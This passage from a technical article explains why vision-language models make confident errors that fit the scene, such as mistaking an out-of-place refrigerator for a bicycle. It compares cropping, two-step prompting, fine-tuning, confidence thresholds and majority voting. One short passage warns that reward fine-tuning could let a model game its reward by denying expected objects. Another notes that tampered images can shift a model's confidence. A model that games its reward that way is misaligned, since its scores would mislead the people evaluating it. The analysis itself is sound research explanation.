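|---|---|
| Poor image quality prevents recognition | Produce a clearer version of the image |
| The model doesn't recognize the thing | Name it and describe it briefly |
| The model knows the fact but needs the name to recall it | Put the name into the question |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Supply one to three relevant facts |

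Running every test on every question would be slow and would require knowing the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers to predict the failure from the model's internal numbers before the model answered. This works only for models whose internals are accessible. The researchers tested four open models on questions about plants and animals and on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

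Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 6.3% to 45.6% on the plant and animal questions, and Gemma-3-12B went from 31.0% to 63.9% on the other set.

These gains don't show how much the diagnosis contributed, because GPT-5, a stronger model, supplied names and facts. Missing facts were usually the most common failure, and correcting them produced the largest share of the gain in most cases. Separating the effect of choosing the right remedy from the effect of GPT-5's help would require a comparison in which every question received the same help, or help chosen at random, and the main results don't include one.

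The order of the questions also applies to scene errors, but the gains don't. "What is against the wall?" requires no facts beyond the object's name, so the last two rows of the table hardly apply. The recognition test also needs to change, because its wrong names were of the same general type as the right one. For a refrigerator, they might be "oven" and "washing machine". A model could reject both and still call the refrigerator a bicycle, so a test for scene errors should include "bicycle".

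The image-quality branch is even less certain. The original collections had no poor images, so Vo and colleagues started with pictures that a model recognized, then blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded them until the model no longer recognized them. The classifiers were very good at detecting this artificial damage, but real photographs have other problems, such as one object hiding part of another.

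Repairing a photograph with an image generator is also especially risky for scene errors, because the generator has to fill in details the photograph lacks. If it fills in a dim shape against a street wall with what usually stands there, it could turn a refrigerator into a clear image of a bicycle. Cropping the original photograph or taking a new one avoids this risk.

### When cropping costs correct answers

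DO-Bench suggests that cropping helps with unexpected objects, but it has no crops of objects that belong in their scenes. The surroundings may be useful for those objects. When Vilas and colleagues hid the surroundings, InternVL3.5-14B's score fell by 15 percentage points, but LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose, so the effect of cropping depends on the model.

Suppose that showing a model only a crop lowers its accuracy on ordinary objects by those 15 percentage points but raises its accuracy on out-of-place ones by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show an out-of-place object, cropping every photograph would add about 15 correct answers and lose about 143. Cropping them all would increase the total number of correct answers only if more than a third of the objects were out of place. The real loss may be smaller, because Vilas and colleagues covered the surroundings with grey and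 didn't enlarge the object.

A crop is therefore safer as a second look than as a replacement for the full photograph. It does no harm when the two answers agree, and when they differ, the user knows which photographs to open. The cluster view in DO-Bench is a possible compromise because it enlarges the object but keeps its neighbours. A pile of discarded furniture near the refrigerator might even help the model find the right answer.

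Cropping an image to the object also requires locating the object first. In DO-Bench, people checked that every crop contained it, but in an automatic system the model or another program would have to choose the area. If it chose a bicycle further along the wall, the close-up would confirm the wrong answer.

### Describing the image before reading the text

When accompanying text causes an error, the simplest remedy is to leave it out. But a caption or a resident's note may contain information the user needs. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested a way to keep the text but delay it.

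System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA) sends the model two requests. In the first, the model receives the image and the question, but not the text, and describes what it sees. In the second, it receives the question, the text and its own description, but not the image, and gives a final answer. It is instructed to prefer the description over the text when they conflict, unless the description expresses low confidence or says that the relevant detail isn't visible.

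The researchers tested this on 499 strange images, such as ice cream in a microwave, each paired with a sentence describing the ordinary version of the scene. They compared it with giving the model everything at once, and with a two-step version in which the model could read the text from the start. The second comparison shows how much of the benefit comes from withholding the text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

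| Model | Image and text together | Two steps, text visible throughout | Two steps, text withheld at first (S2VA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

S2VA helped five of the six models, but most of the gain came from working in two steps. Withholding the text added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and between 3 and 9 points for four others, but made Kimi K2.5 worse. GPT-5.1 also recovered much of its loss with a single request, reaching 73.5% when prompted to list the visual and written evidence separately before answering.

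The wording of the questions makes these results harder to interpret. Many were about what is usual, not what the picture showed. For example, the expected answer to "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?" was "fork", because the image showed a fork, but "spoon" is also a good answer. Even without any text, the models' accuracies were only between 8.6% and 56.3%, and some of their errors may come from reasonable readings of the question. Asking for a description first may have helped partly by making it clear that the question was about the picture.

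The benefit of S2VA also depended on which model wrote the misleading text. Gemini 3 Flash had written the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with image and text together and 85% with S2VA. The other three models in this comparison did worse with S2VA. Kimi K2.5, for example, fell from 88% to 72%.

Lai and Huang also tested S2VA on a broader mixture of strange and ordinary images with true, false and irrelevant text. It raised the accuracy of four models, including GPT-5.1 from 36.8% to 80.0%, but lowered that of Qwen3-VL Instruct from 74.3% to 69.6%. Some of Qwen3-VL Instruct's answers became vaguer. For example, it had identified a cricket correctly, but with S2VA it answered "grasshopper or katydid". The researchers suggest that text can help some models settle on a specific name, and that withholding it removes this help.

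S2VA requires two requests, and in these tests an answer took about 1.5 times as long. For the crew, it could stop the resident's note from leading the model to mistake a refrigerator for a bicycle. It would not help if the street had caused the error, because the model writes its description from an image of the whole street. The description would then mention a bicycle, the note would appear to confirm it, and the second step would have no image to check against. If covering the surroundings has shown that they contribute to the error, the first step should also use a cropped image.

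### Training on unexpected objects

Unlike cropping and S2VA, which change the model's input, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Li and colleagues, who built the ORIC benchmark, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions. These questions were made the same way as the benchmark's and split evenly between the same two types, but they used different photographs.

The training method was reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, each with some reasoning and a final yes or no. A response earned one point for a correct answer and one for following the required format. Training made responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. It went through the 600 questions 15 times on four Nvidia H100 processors.

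| Result on ORIC | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 79.55 | 82.79 |
| Unexpected present objects denied | 25.5% | 24.1% |
| Expected absent objects affirmed | 15.3% | 10.2% |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but it came mostly from fewer false affirmations. Per 1,000 questions of each kind, the trained model made about 52 fewer false affirmations and only about 14 fewer false denials, and chance could explain the drop in false denials. The training would therefore make the model less likely to report a bicycle that isn't there, but would hardly reduce how often it misses the refrigerator.

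Telling the original model to think step by step didn't help (its macro F1 was 78.46), so the gain didn't come simply from asking the model to reason. Li and colleagues didn't train a second copy on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so the gain may not have come from the unusual objects either. The reward checked only the final answer and the format, so the training didn't directly reward basing the written reasoning on the image.

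In all 600 questions, the answer that fit the scene was meant to be wrong. A model trained this way could learn to earn rewards by rejecting that answer, for example by saying "no" whenever an object seemed likely. That habit would improve its score on ORIC but cause errors on ordinary photographs, where most expected objects are present.

The obvious check is to test the model on ordinary questions, such as those in POPE, before and after training, but Li and colleagues don't report doing this. They did test it on 200 questions from AMBER, a benchmark about objects, attributes and relations in mostly ordinary scenes, and macro F1 rose from 87.48 to 90.49. On 200 questions about figures and visual illusions from the HallusionBench benchmark, it rose from 69.37 to 69.81. These samples are too small to establish an improvement, but they make a large loss unlikely.

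### Counting the answers that a remedy breaks

The table compares the remedies by the errors they suit, what they cost and how they might harm answers that were already right.

| Remedy | Suits errors caused by | Cost | Risk to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, no accompanying text | Misleading text | Almost none | The text may have been right |
| Cropping | A small object or misleading surroundings | Another request, and a way to find the object | The surroundings may have helped |
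| Describing the image first | Misleading text that the user can't leave out | Two requests and a longer wait | Names may become less specific |
| Fine-tuning on unexpected objects | A tendency to affirm expected objects | A model that the user can train, labelled questions and powerful hardware | Unknown for ordinary scenes |

A user should first try the remedies that need fewer resources, and test each one on a random sample of answers rather than only on known errors, because a sample of only wrong answers can't show whether a remedy breaks correct ones. The user should also count improved and worsened answers separately, since the net change can hide many worsened answers. For Qwen3-VL Instruct, the final step of S2VA improved 150 answers compared with using the description alone, but made 52 worse.

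Suppose the crew checks 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Cropping every photograph corrects 12 of the errors but spoils 15 of the 180 correct answers, leaving 23 errors. If the crew had tested cropping on only the 20 errors, they would have measured a success rate of 60%.

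## Using confidence and repeated answers to decide when to abstain

Remedies such as cropping are meant to correct wrong answers. A system can also abstain, either by withholding an answer that seems doubtful or by passing it to a person. For example, the waste-collection crew could accept most of the model's answers and open only the photographs for which its confidence is low. This works only if confidence tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, and with contextually plausible errors it often isn't.

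### What a threshold does

Researchers had long studied abstention in other areas of machine learning. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied it to questions about images. One of their concerns was people with impaired sight, who often cannot check an answer themselves.

One way to decide when to abstain is to give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if wrong answers tend to get lower scores, also lowers risk.

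Systems A and B from the earlier example show what a confidence threshold can achieve. Each gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A's errors are mostly random, while B's are mostly plausible. Suppose each system withholds its 200 least confident answers, and these include 85% of its random errors but only 10% of its plausible ones, because it is confident in most of its plausible errors.

| | System A | System B |
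|---|---|---|
| Random errors withheld | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 |
| Plausible errors withheld | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All errors withheld | 70 | 25 |
| Errors among the 800 answers given | 30 | 75 |
| Error rate among the answers given | 3.75% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers withheld | 130 | 175 |

Withholding 200 answers at random would leave an error rate of 10%, so the threshold hardly helps System B. Of B's 75 remaining errors, 72 are plausible, and a check against context would miss those too.

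A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every level of coverage, not just at one threshold. The next table gives four points on the curve for each system, again with invented figures.

| Share of questions answered | Error rate, System A | Error rate, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 3.75% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 7.5% |

To read the curve, a user picks the highest acceptable error rate and finds the largest share of questions the system can answer without exceeding it. A user who accepts 4% can have System A answer 80% of the questions. System B's error rate stays well above 4% even when it answers only 20%.

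Even accurate models can have low coverage when little risk is allowed. The best models that Whitehead and colleagues tested were right on more than 70% of the questions in VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. But with the models' own probabilities as the measure of confidence and a 1% risk limit, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. Training a separate component to predict whether an answer was correct raised one model's coverage from 6.8% to 15.6%. The 1% limit was very strict because an answer got full credit only if it matched those of at least four out of ten people. These models are also several years old.

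### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. A score ranks well if correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, even if the scores aren't calibrated.

How well a confidence threshold filters out errors depends on whether the model gives wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A threshold between 98% and 99% would remove every error from a model that gives all its wrong answers 98% confidence and all its correct ones 99%, even though that model is poorly calibrated.

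Correcting the calibration therefore doesn't necessarily improve abstention. An adjustment that changes the scores but keeps their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling, a popular adjustment that fits a single number to labelled examples, because they considered it to be one that keeps the order.

Good calibration over a whole test can also hide plausible errors. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 95%. It is right on 931 of 950 photographs of ordinary scenes and on 20 of 50 photographs of out-of-place objects. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, so it appears well calibrated, but its accuracy on the out-of-place objects is only 40%.

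AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

Suppose the wrong answer at 0.7 is a plausible error and the model gives it 0.95 instead. It now outranks all three correct answers, so only three of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

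### Token probability and stated confidence

The confidence signal that takes the least computation comes from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes its answer. If the model gave "bicycle" a probability of 0.67, that number can serve as its confidence. Token entropy can also be used. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens become likely. Both signals require access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

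Temperature strongly affects token entropy. At a low temperature, probability concentrates on the likeliest token, which makes answers more consistent but also makes almost all of them look certain. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* and found that the highest token entropy in a short answer had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1. When they ran the model again at a temperature of 1 just to measure entropy, the AUROC rose to 0.75.

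A user without access to probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but this is one of the weakest signals. In the same comparison, 80.7% of the readable responses gave the maximum confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong, and 9.6% of all responses couldn't be read as a number. Larger models were no better in either respect.

A method called P(true) works better. It asks the model whether its own answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the confidence score. P(true) also improved with model size, from an average AUROC of 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and the model judges its answer using the same photograph and the same expectations about streets that led it to answer "bicycle".

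### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and see how well they agree. This requires no access to the model's internals. (Comparing the answers of different models is a separate method, covered in the next section.)

Simply counting identical answers would treat "bicycle" and "a bike" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Another language model usually does the grouping, by judging whether each of two answers implies the other. If *p* is the share of the answers that fall into a group, the semantic entropy is:

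SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum is over all groups, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the result is in units called nats. Seifi and colleagues weight each group by the probabilities of its answers, but each group's share of the answers works when a model's probabilities aren't available.

Suppose the crew's system asks what is against the wall ten times and gets "bicycle" nine times and "refrigerator" once:

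SE = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats

If the ten answers are spread evenly over five names, each name has a share of 0.2:

SE = −5 × (0.2 ln 0.2) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats

Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. With a threshold of 1 nat, the system would withhold the evenly spread answers but accept "bicycle". Nine answers of "refrigerator" and one of "bicycle" would also give 0.33 nats, because the formula uses only the group sizes, not whether any of the answers is correct.

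Short answers are also a problem because models often give the same one every time. All the samples then fall into a single group, and the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. With ten samples per question, Seifi and colleagues found an average of only 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, both multiple-choice tests, but 5.6 on MM-Vet, where the model gives short answers in its own words. An open question such as "What is against the wall?" therefore gives this method more variation to measure than a list of options does.

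### Why a steady expectation looks like certainty

Ten answers to the same question about a photograph are not independent, because the model receives the same image each time. If the surrounding street biases the model toward identifying a dim object as a bicycle, that bias is present in every sample.

In the earlier Bayes calculation for the dim photograph, the bicycle was more probable than the refrigerator by only 2 to 1, so a model that followed the formula would be unsure, and a threshold of 0.8 would withhold its answer. Suppose the photograph is darker, and the pixels match a refrigerator only three times better than a bicycle. A bicycle is still 60 times more likely on a street, so the odds favor a bicycle by 20 to 1, or about 95%, which is above the threshold. If the system drew ten answers at those odds, all ten would be "bicycle" about 61% of the time, giving a semantic entropy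 of zero.

If the expectation is accurate, 20 of every 21 such photographs show a bicycle, so the model's 95% confidence is justified. But it also answers "bicycle" with the same confidence for the one photograph that shows a refrigerator. Any confidence threshold that withholds this wrong answer also withholds the 20 correct ones.

Confidence can be just as misleading when the photograph is clear, if the model still answers from what it expects to see. Models did this with the altered animals and logos in the study by Vo and colleagues.

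Low semantic entropy shows only that the model's answers are consistent, so an implausible error would also go undetected if the model always made it. If something about the refrigerator's shape led the model to answer "giraffe" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy would be zero, though a person reading the answer would notice the error.

### How well the signals rank answers

Seifi and colleagues compared methods that require no training, using five benchmarks and 12 open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. The methods' AUROCs, averaged over the benchmarks, ranged from 0.59 to 0.74.

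The table shows some of them, along with the number of times the model has to run for each question, including the run that produces the answer. The last column gives the share of short-answer questions that a system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%.

| Signal | Cost | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, all benchmarks | Short-answer coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
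| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Highest token entropy, low temperature | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 32% |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 49% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 11 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 47% |
| Kernel language entropy, ten answers | 11 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 51% |

Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that counts two answers as partly similar, instead of putting them in either the same group or different ones. It did best overall, but for short answers, token entropy at the higher temperature was almost as good and took a fraction of the computation.

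On the short-answer questions, the best method reached 51% coverage at a 20% error rate. A method that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have reached about 78%. The models were right on 620 of every 1,000 questions, so such a method could give those 620 answers plus 155 wrong ones, or 775 in total, before its error rate reached 20%. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong answers that the models gave with confidence and that none of the methods flagged.

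Recalibrating the scores, by using labelled examples to convert each one into a probability of error, did not close the gap. The predicted and actual error rates still differed by an average of 0.11 to 0.13 for every method, and giving every answer the same probability of error did equally well.

Explicitly allowing the model to abstain helped more. The researchers ran the model once more with an instruction to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure, and treated any question it answered that way as doubtful. They combined this with token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. The AUROC for short answers rose to 0.81, using only three runs. However, coverage at 20% risk was still 49%, so the better ranking didn't let the system answer more questions at that error rate.

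The results are grouped by answer length, benchmark and model, not by type of error, so they don't show how well any of these methods handles contextually plausible errors. The overall AUROC is an average over all the wrong answers, so it depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.9 for random errors and 0.5, which is chance, for plausible ones. If a system makes 80 random errors and 20 plausible ones, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it makes 20 random errors and 80 plausible ones, the overall AUROC is 0.58. A published value of 0.82 could therefore come from a method that can't tell plausible errors from correct answers.

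### Measuring how much the answer depends on the image

If a model would be equally confident without the image, its confidence isn't evidence that it used the image. Several recent methods try to measure how much a model's confidence depends on the image.

VAUQ, by Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, compares the model's uncertainty before and after hiding part of the picture. It works in four steps:

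1. The model answers the question, and the program records the average token entropy.
2. The program uses attention weights to find the image patches that contributed most to the answer.
3. It hides those patches and measures the entropy again. The increase is the image-information score.
4. It multiplies this score by a weight, α, and subtracts the result from the original entropy. A high final value means the answer is doubtful.

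The researchers tested VAUQ on ViLP, which pairs pictures that agree with common knowledge with pictures that contradict it, and asks the same question about both. Of the tests of these methods, this one comes closest to giving a separate result for plausible errors. The table gives the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Score | LLaVA, agrees | Qwen, agrees | LLaVA, contradicts | Qwen, contradicts |
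|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.445 |
| Image-information score | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Both combined (VAUQ) | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.601 |

Token entropy did well for LLaVA on pictures that agreed with common knowledge but was slightly worse than guessing for both models on pictures that contradicted it. The image-information score showed the opposite pattern. VAUQ kept nearly all of entropy's advantage on the ordinary pictures and most of the image score's advantage on the others.

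These results support the argument that expectation can produce confident errors, but the expectation here comes from general knowledge, not the scene. Both models are also fairly old. Across all four models and four datasets it was tested on, VAUQ's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, and it beat the eight other methods in 14 of the 16 model-dataset combinations.

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to do a similar job. Their method, BICR, reads the model's internal numbers just before the model begins to answer and estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. During training, the classifier processes each question twice, once with the real image and once with a completely black one. If the model answered the question correctly, the classifier is penalized unless its confidence with the real image exceeds its confidence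 with the black one by a set margin. With a margin of 0.2 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1.

After training, BICR needs only the real image, so it adds almost no computation to answering a question. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions from one dataset and tested it on that dataset and six sources it hadn't been trained on. Of the eight methods they compared, BICR had the best average AUROC over five open models, 0.786, and the best average calibration. It works only for models whose internals are accessible.

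*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) presents VIG-TUQ, which gives more weight to the entropy of tokens that depend more on the image. It measures this dependence by how much the token probabilities change when the image is removed and how much attention each token gives to the image patches. Averaged over seven models, its AUROC on four datasets ranged from 0.631 to 0.684, compared with 0.612 to 0.650 for plain token entropy.

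VIG-TUQ weights each token by its share of a total over the whole answer. If the answer is a single token, that token gets all the weight, however little it depends on the image, so VIG-TUQ ranks such answers exactly as plain entropy does. The method may help with longer descriptions, but it can do little for a one-word answer such as "bicycle".

VASE, a 2025 method in Seifi and colleagues' comparison, contrasts the groups of repeated answers that a model gives for the original image with those it gives for a noisy copy. With five answers per question, its average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy with five answers and 0.71 with ten. Adding the noisy copy therefore improved AUROC about as much as sampling five more answers for the original image.

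### The street is part of the image

These methods were designed mainly to catch answers that come from the question or from general knowledge. They have more trouble catching scene errors because the scene is in the image. If a model is shown a refrigerator on a street and answers "bicycle" because it recognizes the street, its answer depends on the image, but not on the part that shows the refrigerator.

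The choice of what to hide therefore matters. The table gives invented entropies for two answers to "What is against the wall?" They are the wrong answer "bicycle" for the refrigerator in the street and the correct answer "suitcase" for a photograph of a bare hallway, where the surroundings don't suggest any particular object.

| | "Bicycle" (wrong) | "Suitcase" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy with the full image | 0.3 | 0.5 |
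| Entropy with the object hidden | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Entropy with the whole image hidden | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubt score, object hidden | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 |
| Doubt score, whole image hidden | 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 |

The doubt scores follow VAUQ's formula with α set to 1. Entropy alone makes the wrong answer look more certain than the correct one. Hiding the whole image doesn't fix this, because it removes the street along with the refrigerator, which makes "bicycle" seem to depend heavily on the image. When only the object is hidden, the street stays visible and the model's confidence in "bicycle" drops only slightly, so "bicycle" correctly gets the higher doubt score.

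BICR trains with a completely black image, so it could have this weakness. However, its classifier also learns from the model's mistakes and may pick up other signs of error. VAUQ hides only selected patches, which is closer to what detecting a scene error requires. But it chooses them by attention weights, and in the published examples it hid 60% of the patches, which could include much of the street.

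Hiding only the object can also make correct answers look doubtful. If a real bicycle leans against the wall and the program hides it, the street still makes "bicycle" a likely answer. The entropy stays low, so the correct answer gets the same doubt score as the wrong one. A system that withholds such answers would withhold many correct ones, because most objects are where people expect them. This is consistent with the results on ViLP, where the image-information score alone was much worse than entropy on pictures that agreed with common knowledge.

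### Independent tests and missing results

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested VAUQ and BICR against simpler versions of the same methods, using photographs and questions from blind people. The AUROC in these tests measures how well each score separates clear inputs from three kinds of unclear ones: poor images, badly worded questions, and questions that don't fit the image clearly. It doesn't measure how well the scores detect wrong answers.

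| Score, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Poor image | Unclear question | Unclear combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Entropy without hiding any patches | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| BICR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| BICR without the black-image comparison | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The parts of VAUQ and BICR that measure dependence on the image added between 0.01 and 0.04. The margins of error are 0.04 to 0.07, so the gains could be due to chance. BICR also performed close to guessing when the problem lay in the combination of question and image. A photograph of a refrigerator in a street isn't unclear in any of these ways, so the results are little evidence about scene errors, but they are a reason not to expect much from measuring image dependence in general.

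The same researchers found that some scores may do well for the wrong reason. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separated poor images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images, and refusals are presumably longer than ordinary answers. Length wouldn't reveal a confident wrong answer such as "bicycle", which is as short as a correct answer such as "refrigerator".

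In another experiment, closer to the crew's problem, they altered computer-generated scenes, or the questions about them, and looked for correct answers that became wrong. The uncertainty score for the altered input separated these new errors from the other answers with a median AUROC of 0.69 across the models and methods. For the change in score between the original and altered inputs, the median was only 0.60, so an increase in uncertainty was only a weak sign that the alteration had caused an error.

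None of these studies reports a separate main result for errors that fit the scene. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested BICR on all 9,000 POPE questions, but their main results combine these with data from six other sources. Comparing BICR's AUROC on POPE's random and adversarial sets would be a simple first step.

*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to breaking results down by type of error. Its method checks for conflict among the model's internal features and doesn't measure dependence on the image. It improved average AUROC by 4%, 10% and 7% on three models, and did particularly well on questions about recognizing scenes. But the paper's five categories describe what the question asks for, such as an object, a scene or a relation, so the wrong answers "bicycle" and "giraffe" for the refrigerator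 would fall into the same category.

### Choosing a threshold

Whitehead and colleagues also proposed a way to choose a threshold from the harm that a wrong answer does. The scoring is as in the earlier example about guessing, with a penalty of *c* points for a wrong answer. (Partly correct answers earn part of a point.) If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, giving it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than zero when:

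*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 3, the system should answer only if *p* is above 0.75, and with a penalty of 10, only if *p* is above about 0.91. The rule treats the confidence score as a real probability, so the score needs to be calibrated. If it isn't, a user can instead try different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one that earns the most points, as the researchers did.

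The examples should include out-of-place objects, with separate results for them. A threshold chosen using only ordinary photographs could have a low error rate on them and still let through most of the refrigerators labelled "bicycle". The crew should also check a random sample of the answers that pass. Confidence is even less dependable if outsiders can submit images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered image can change a model's confidence without changing its answer.

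Sometimes a system scores higher without a confidence threshold. With a penalty of 3, Systems A and B each earn 600 points if they answer all 1,000 questions. Withholding the 200 least confident answers raises A's total to 680 but lowers B's to 500, because B gives up 175 correct answers to avoid 25 errors. With a penalty of 10, A scores 470 after withholding and B scores −25, so the crew would do better to ignore all of System B's answers than to rely on that threshold.

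## Using a second model to check answers

When a model's own confidence doesn't reveal its plausible errors, a system can use other models to check the answers. It can put the same question to several models and take the majority answer, or it can show a judge model the image, the question and one answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Repeated answers from one model all reflect the same expectations, but a different model may have different ones. Checking this way helps less when the models often make the same mistake.

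### Taking the majority

Suppose three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of the models are wrong, and the chance of that is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

For yes/no questions, the majority would therefore be wrong 2.8% of the time. For open questions, 2.8% is an upper limit, because two wrong models may give different names. If each wrong answer were equally likely to be any of five names, a wrong name would win a majority about 0.6% of the time. In another 2.2% of cases, no name would have a majority, and the system could pass the photograph to a person.

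If the three models always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra models add nothing.

Contextually plausible errors probably fall between these cases. Suppose the waste-collection crew has 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show an out-of-place object, such as the refrigerator in the street. Each model is wrong on 30 of those 50 photographs and on 70 of the other 950. Within each group, the models' errors are independent, but when models are wrong about the same photograph, they give the same wrong name.

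| | Errors by one model | Errors by the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-place objects (50 photographs) | 30 | 32 |
| Ordinary objects (950 photographs) | 70 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 47 |

Voting halves errors, but all of the improvement is on ordinary photographs. On out-of-place objects, the majority vote does slightly worse than a single model, because voting helps only when each model is right more often than wrong. These objects account for 69% of the majority vote's errors, compared with 30% of a single model's.

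The crew could instead accept an answer only when all three models agree. About 11 of the roughly 770 accepted answers would then be wrong, and a person would have to look at the other 230 photographs. But if the same 30 out-of-place objects misled all three models into the same wrong answers, all 30 errors would be accepted.

### Why models settle on the same wrong name

In the earlier Bayes calculation, a model answers "bicycle" for the dim photograph whenever it treats a bicycle as more than 30 times as likely on a street as a refrigerator. The calculation used a ratio of 60, but a model that had learned a ratio of 40 would give the same answer. Two models can therefore make the same mistake without having identical expectations, as long as both have learned from similar photographs that bicycles are much more common on streets than refrigerators are.

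Random errors do not lead different models toward the same wrong answer. If something about the refrigerator's shape leads one model to answer "giraffe", there is no particular reason for a second model to do the same, so a vote will usually remove the error. Majority voting therefore tends to remove the errors that a check against context would also catch.

In the study by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 75.7% of the five models' answers about altered pictures matched the normal version, which gives a rough measure of how often models share errors on images. If all five answered the same questions, then three or more gave the same wrong answer on at least 59% of them. (If a share *f* of the questions had such a majority, the average share of matching answers could be at most *f* + 0.4(1 − *f*), which reaches 0.757 only when *f* is about 0.6.) A vote among those models would then have been wrong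 on most of the questions. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, which seldom contradict expectations.

COCOo would allow a more direct measurement, because six models had to name the same out-of-place objects. One could count how often two models give the same wrong name when both misname an object, and compare that rate with the rate for objects that belong in the scene.

### Asking a judge model

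A judge model has an easier task than the model that answered, since it only has to accept or reject a name. But many models give reasons for their answers, and a judge that reads them sees support for the answer whether or not it is right. For the refrigerator mistaken for a bicycle, the model might write that the object leans against the wall at the edge of the pavement, where people often leave bicycles.

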